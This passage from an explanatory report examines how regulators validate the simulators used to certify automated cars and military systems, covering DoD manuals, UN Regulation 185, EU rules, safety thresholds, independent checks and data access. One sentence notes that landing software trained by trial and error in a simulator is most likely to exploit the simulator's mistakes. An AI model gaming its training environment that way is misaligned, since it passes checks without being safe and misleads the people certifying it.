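| NASA-STD-7009 | Credibility scores on several factors | Each programme | A record of past use counts towards credibility |
| UN rules on automated driving | Credibility criteria, documented scope and limitations | Mostly the manufacturer, in its safety case | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
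| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Credibility assessment | The manufacturer, or the authority for automated parking | Reports from service |

DoD Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This is an important gap because the manual would not cover landing software that learned by trial and error in a simulator, which is the kind most likely to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The rules for validating the simulator would still apply. The two guidebooks from 2025 give more detailed advice, including on autonomy, but they describe good practice and don't prescribe methods.

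The UN rules are the newest. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the same technical requirements under two international agreements. They form a global technical regulation under one and UN Regulation 185 under the other, according to UNECE (2026). UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the requirements. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, test their cars virtually, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after launch. They must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough.

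Simulators must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. An amendment that UNECE published two weeks before the vote requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This documentation is close to a domain of validity, but its usefulness to an assessor will depend on whether the entries are specific, such as "not validated in heavy rain", or vague, such as "accuracy may vary".

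Much of the detail will be in a guidance document that is still a draft. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers a framework for judging simulators. The forum will consider the document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that some countries wanted the guidance sooner, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

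The rules may therefore apply before the guidance is final. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules told AFP he expected them to enter into force in January 2027, The Korea Herald reported. UN News gave a date about a month after the vote. January seems more likely for Regulation 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation under that agreement. The working group's mandate runs for another three years, so further changes are likely.

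### Who sets the threshold

None of these frameworks sets a single failure rate that every system must meet. The UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) notes that the draft prescribed no single performance metric. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

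A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable death rate. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers may choose another measure if they can show that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable transport services. By the rule of three, showing the footnote's rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the most of one type that a manufacturer can register in a year under the EU's small-series scheme, would have to drive day and night for more than two years to reach that total.

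Regulators have good reason not to require such a number before launch, because no manufacturer could demonstrate it. A number that suits a motorway lorry may also be wrong for a slow shuttle bus. According to UNECE's record of the vote, carmakers and their suppliers welcomed the UN rules partly because the rules leave room for innovation.

A manufacturer that chooses both the measure and the threshold can choose ones that its product will pass. Instead of setting a universal threshold, regulators could address this by requiring manufacturers to commit to a threshold before the deciding trials and to justify it, as the US military already requires its test organisations to do for simulators.

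Thresholds are easier to set when the ODD is small. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h, as a first step towards letting manufacturers sell driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers. It lists test scenarios, such as an object behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and the approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest person or object that the car must detect, which could make a test much easier or harder.

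### Who checks the simulator

In US operational testing, an operational test agency separate from the developer accredits simulations. DOT&E also does its own analysis of the results for programmes it oversees. Before the current manual took effect, however, the F-35 programme accredited its own simulator.

For cars, outside checks depend more on audits and a limited number of confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the draft UN rules, would let an assessor run these tests virtually if they fell within the toolchain's scope. Virtual tests would save time and could include dangerous scenarios. But if the assessor used the manufacturer's own simulator, the tests could repeat every error in the simulator even while confirming that the manufacturer had reported its results honestly.

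Under the older of the two UN agreements, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a weak check in one country can affect the rest. The other agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

Developers can reasonably object that outsiders would take years to understand a complex simulator, and regulators may not have the staff to try. A blind test would avoid much of this. For the drone, an examiner could choose 50 landings, have the developer submit a prediction for each, and then watch the real landings, all without needing the simulator's code. The Department of Defense similarly requires its testers of AI models to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. The drone test would not reveal very rare failures, but it would show how well the simulator predicts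 landings that the developer did not choose.

### Access to the data

An outsider can't check a prediction without the simulated results, the matching real ones and the exposure data. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold all three, because scenario libraries and driving logs are expensive to build and useful to competitors. They may also fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will find a simulated crash and present it as proof that the company knew about a fault. That fear could discourage the searches that make a system safer. Armed forces also have a reason to withhold data, because a list of conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy.

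A buyer can settle access in the contract. DoD Manual 5000.102 tells programme managers to secure access to contractors' simulators, test data and experts. DoD warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that intellectual property restrictions may otherwise keep a system's decision software out of the government's simulations. A road regulator doesn't buy the vehicles it regulates, so it has to get access through the law.

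The drafting of the UN rules shows how easily this can be overlooked. In May 2026, experts found that the working group had left out text it had already agreed, and prepared revisions. The missing text was a proposal by the international carmakers' association. Judging by its title in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, it covered how long and in what form to keep data from validating simulations. If a manufacturer does not keep those data, an investigator cannot later find out whether the simulator's results already differed from real-world results before a crash.

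The June amendments also require cars to record images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a triggering event. An investigator could use the recording to reconstruct the event in the manufacturer's simulator, run the same software release through it, and check whether the simulated car makes the same mistake. Each serious incident could then become a paired trial that the manufacturer did not select. But the manufacturer would have to keep every release and the matching simulator version working, and let someone else run them.
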